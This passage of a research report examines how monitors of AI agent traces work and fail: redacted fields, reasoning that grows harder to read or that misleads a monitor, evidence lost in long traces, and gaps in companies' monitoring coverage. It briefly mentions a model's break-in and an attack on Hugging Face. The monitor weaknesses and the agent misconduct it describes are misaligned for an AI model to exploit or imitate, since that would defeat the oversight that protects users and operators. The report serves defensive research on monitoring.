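Leong then tried a rule based on information about recipients, which flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the organisation. Combined with the original pattern, it still flagged 45% of them. Such a rule would be useless at a bank whose agent is supposed to email customers. A comparison fact such as "recipient matches the requested customer: yes" is more specific and would clear most of those emails, but Leong did not test one. The experiment is therefore evidence only against bare action patterns and crude checks.

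### Models that have become harder to monitor

The models in METR's comparison date from 2025, and later models may reveal less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before their release. On 2 December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some had weakened faster than they expected.

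OpenAI researchers expect reasoning to become less useful to monitors. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured two abilities that could cause this. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor no steps to read. The second is controlling what the reasoning says. Improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and some changes to a model's design strengthened the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could strengthen the second.

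Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect substitutes for a direct measure of monitoring. A model that can control its reasoning may still report honestly. In December 2025, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not materially reduce monitorability. That result came from what monitors could detect, while the newer work is a forecast based on models' abilities.

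If the forecast is right, redacting actions will weaken monitoring more than it does now. An operator today might mask the recipient's address and rely on the agent's reasoning to reveal if it is wrong. This will become riskier as reasoning becomes less informative, and the evidence in tool arguments and results will be harder to replace.

### An agent's explanation can mislead

More text can also make a real monitor worse. A monitor may too readily accept the explanation an agent gives for its actions in its chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning during its break-in is one example. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can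 fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

Monitors can be too lenient even when they can't see the agent's reasoning. In METR's test, monitors fairly often noticed an unrelated action but did not judge it suspicious enough to flag. Showing more of the trace would not help much in these cases, because the monitor already had the evidence and misjudged it.

An operator could limit the effect of a persuasive explanation by using two monitors, one that reads only the actions and one that also reads the reasoning. An alert from either would send the run to a reviewer, so the explanation could not cancel an alert based on the actions. This would also produce more false alarms. If each monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, the pair could have a rate of up to 2%, and the operator would have to raise both thresholds to bring it back to 1%.

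### Evidence lost in long traces

Length causes a more basic problem, since a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In METR's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of the runs it was supposed to monitor, and DeepSeek R1 could not process 8.7%. For most of its results, METR scored these failures as zero, the same as a run with nothing suspicious in it. Most failures involved traces with visible reasoning, because the reasoning made them longer. Newer models can read far more text, but they may still overlook evidence in it.

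*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well monitors find evidence in inputs of different lengths. One test used 100 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In each, the agent made a decision that the user later objected to, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor read the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision and cite one or two passages as evidence.

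Averaged over three models, monitors cited at least one correct passage in 66.7% of cases in the shortest third of sessions (median length about 9,500 tokens) and 42.2% in the longest third (median about 86,000). The two groups contained different sessions, so the longer ones may also have been harder for reasons other than length.

The researchers then used a program with no language model to organise the evidence before the monitor read it. For each session, the program groups the user's requests, the agent's actions and the agent's reports, and it links related tasks. In the longest sessions, monitors using this organised version cited correct evidence in 53.0% of cases, a gain of nearly 11 points.

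Part of the benefit came solely from how the evidence was arranged. When Sun and colleagues presented the same evidence as a flat list, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model.

Another experiment comes closer to sabotage, although the monitors read programs' code and documentation instead of agents' traces. The researchers changed how parts of the programs behaved while keeping their existing tests passing, then asked monitors to tell 50 altered programs from 50 that needed no warning.

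| Monitor | True positive rate, original | True positive rate, organised | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 86% | 52% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 88% | 38% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 76% | 24% | 12% |

Two percentage points corresponds to a single program, so the gains in the true positive rate could be due to chance. The drop in false alarms for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is more convincing. But even GLM-5.3's rate of 12% is far too high for most operators, since 10,000 honest runs would produce 1,200 false alarms. The task was also unlike real sabotage, because the researchers made the changes and no agent tried to justify them.

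With the organised version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.464 to 0.671 out of 1, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.598. A monitor could similarly find the email in which an agent sent a statement but fail to see what was wrong with it.

### Selecting evidence and withholding it

The monitors did better with a prepared view than with everything at once, but this does not necessarily support redaction, because the program that prepared the view had read the whole record. In the tests on code, the monitor could also search for files that the view had left out. A monitor with a redacted trace cannot retrieve an address it needs if the exporter has masked it.

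The quality of the selection matters too. Sun and colleagues also tested RepoGraph, an existing tool built for another purpose, which shows a monitor a piece of code and the pieces most closely connected to it. Kimi K3 scored 0.555 at locating altered code when given the ordinary files with no selection, 0.681 with the researchers' method and 0.406 with RepoGraph.

Like the researchers' program, an exporter that computes comparison facts has the advantage of reading the full trace before choosing what to pass on. The monitor cannot check that choice, but an operator could let it query the exporter further, for example about whether the same recipient had received other customers' statements. Each answer would disclose a little more about the people in the trace, but much less than the full trace would. None of these experiments tested such follow-up queries.

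### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their monitors

Laboratory results matter only if the companies' own monitoring works in practice, which outsiders have little way to check. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. "Offline" means the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted, so it can find harm but cannot block it.

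GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the harmful actions a monitor should catch. According to GovAI, the published figures do not let outsiders judge how well the whole process works at either company:

- Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard some of them.
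- OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. This means little if the employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Even if one stage of monitoring has a high detection rate, a company can miss many attacks at other stages. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters pass on 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks that reach them. The company then catches 90% × 60% × 80%, or about 43%, of attacks. If the monitor covers only 70% of the company's agents, and attacks are equally common among the rest, the figure falls to about 30%.

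Gaps in monitoring coverage have already mattered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a METR assessment that found Anthropic's internal monitoring left out traffic from outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the agents to which another agent delegates work. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so redaction made no difference in that case.

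The flagging rate depends on how a company makes its synthetic attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. A published miss rate of 1% could therefore be due more to the choice of attacks than to the quality of the monitor.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks similar to real ones. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside a company and test its claims about coverage and detection, and have announced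 a first pilot with OpenAI. GovAI's four figures would not show which parts of a transcript the monitor could read, so a company that redacts its traces should publish that too.

### The missing test of individual fields

METR's comparison in effect tested masking one field, the chain of thought. No published study appears to have masked the other fields of sabotage traces, such as the recipient, the amounts or the tool results, one at a time and measured the change in detection.

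Several studies come close to testing how redaction affects sabotage detection. Xu and colleagues masked parts of a trace, as did Zhu and Pu, but the faults they injected were not an agent's attempt to hide harm. Xu and colleagues also mention TraceElephant, a collection of 220 traces of failed tasks. According to Zhu and Pu, full traces improved the identification of failures in it by up to 76.5% compared with traces that contained only the agents' outputs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) replaced names and email addresses with placeholders in conversations between agents. This barely affected a method for identifying which agent wrote which text, but detecting a misdirected statement, unlike identifying an author, depends on whose address appears in the message.

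A decisive experiment would need tasks that involve private data, such as sending bank statements. Masking email addresses would barely affect detection in a test about Wikipedia or molecules, because the traces would contain few of them. Each masked field should also be the main evidence for at least one kind of harm in the test, or masking it will appear to have no effect on detection.

| Masked field | A harm that the field should reveal |
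|---|---|
| Recipient | A statement goes to the wrong person |
| Amounts | A balance differs from the database |
| Message text | An email to the right person contains another customer's details |
| Tool results | The agent reports success after a check has failed |
| Chain of thought | A wrong action was deliberate |

Masking one field at a time is not enough to show which fields a monitor needs. If the recipient's name appears in both the address field and the message text, masking either one leaves the name visible in the other, so both fields would seem unnecessary. Masking both could hide the harm. Zhu and Pu had seven groups of fields and 128 possible combinations, so they chose 11 to test before seeing any results. With five fields, researchers could test all 32 combinations.

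The researchers might use 200 harmful runs of each kind and 2,000 honest runs, for a total of 3,000 traces. A monitor would read each trace in all 32 combinations, which makes 96,000 readings. The researchers would set a separate threshold for each combination at a false positive rate of 1%, so 20 honest runs would determine each threshold, compared with six in METR's test. If, out of 200 harmful runs, masking the recipient made the monitor miss 30 that it had caught before and catch 10 that it had missed, the detection rate would fall by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.

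The researchers should repeat the test with placeholders, pseudonyms and comparison facts, and with monitors of different strengths. They should also compare agents with and without information about which fields the exporter masks. If detection of wrong recipients fell sharply with placeholders but recovered with comparison facts, the bank could hide its customers' addresses from the monitor with little effect on that check. If detection stayed low even when the trace included a statement that the recipient was wrong, the problem would be the monitor, and giving it the addresses would be unlikely to help.
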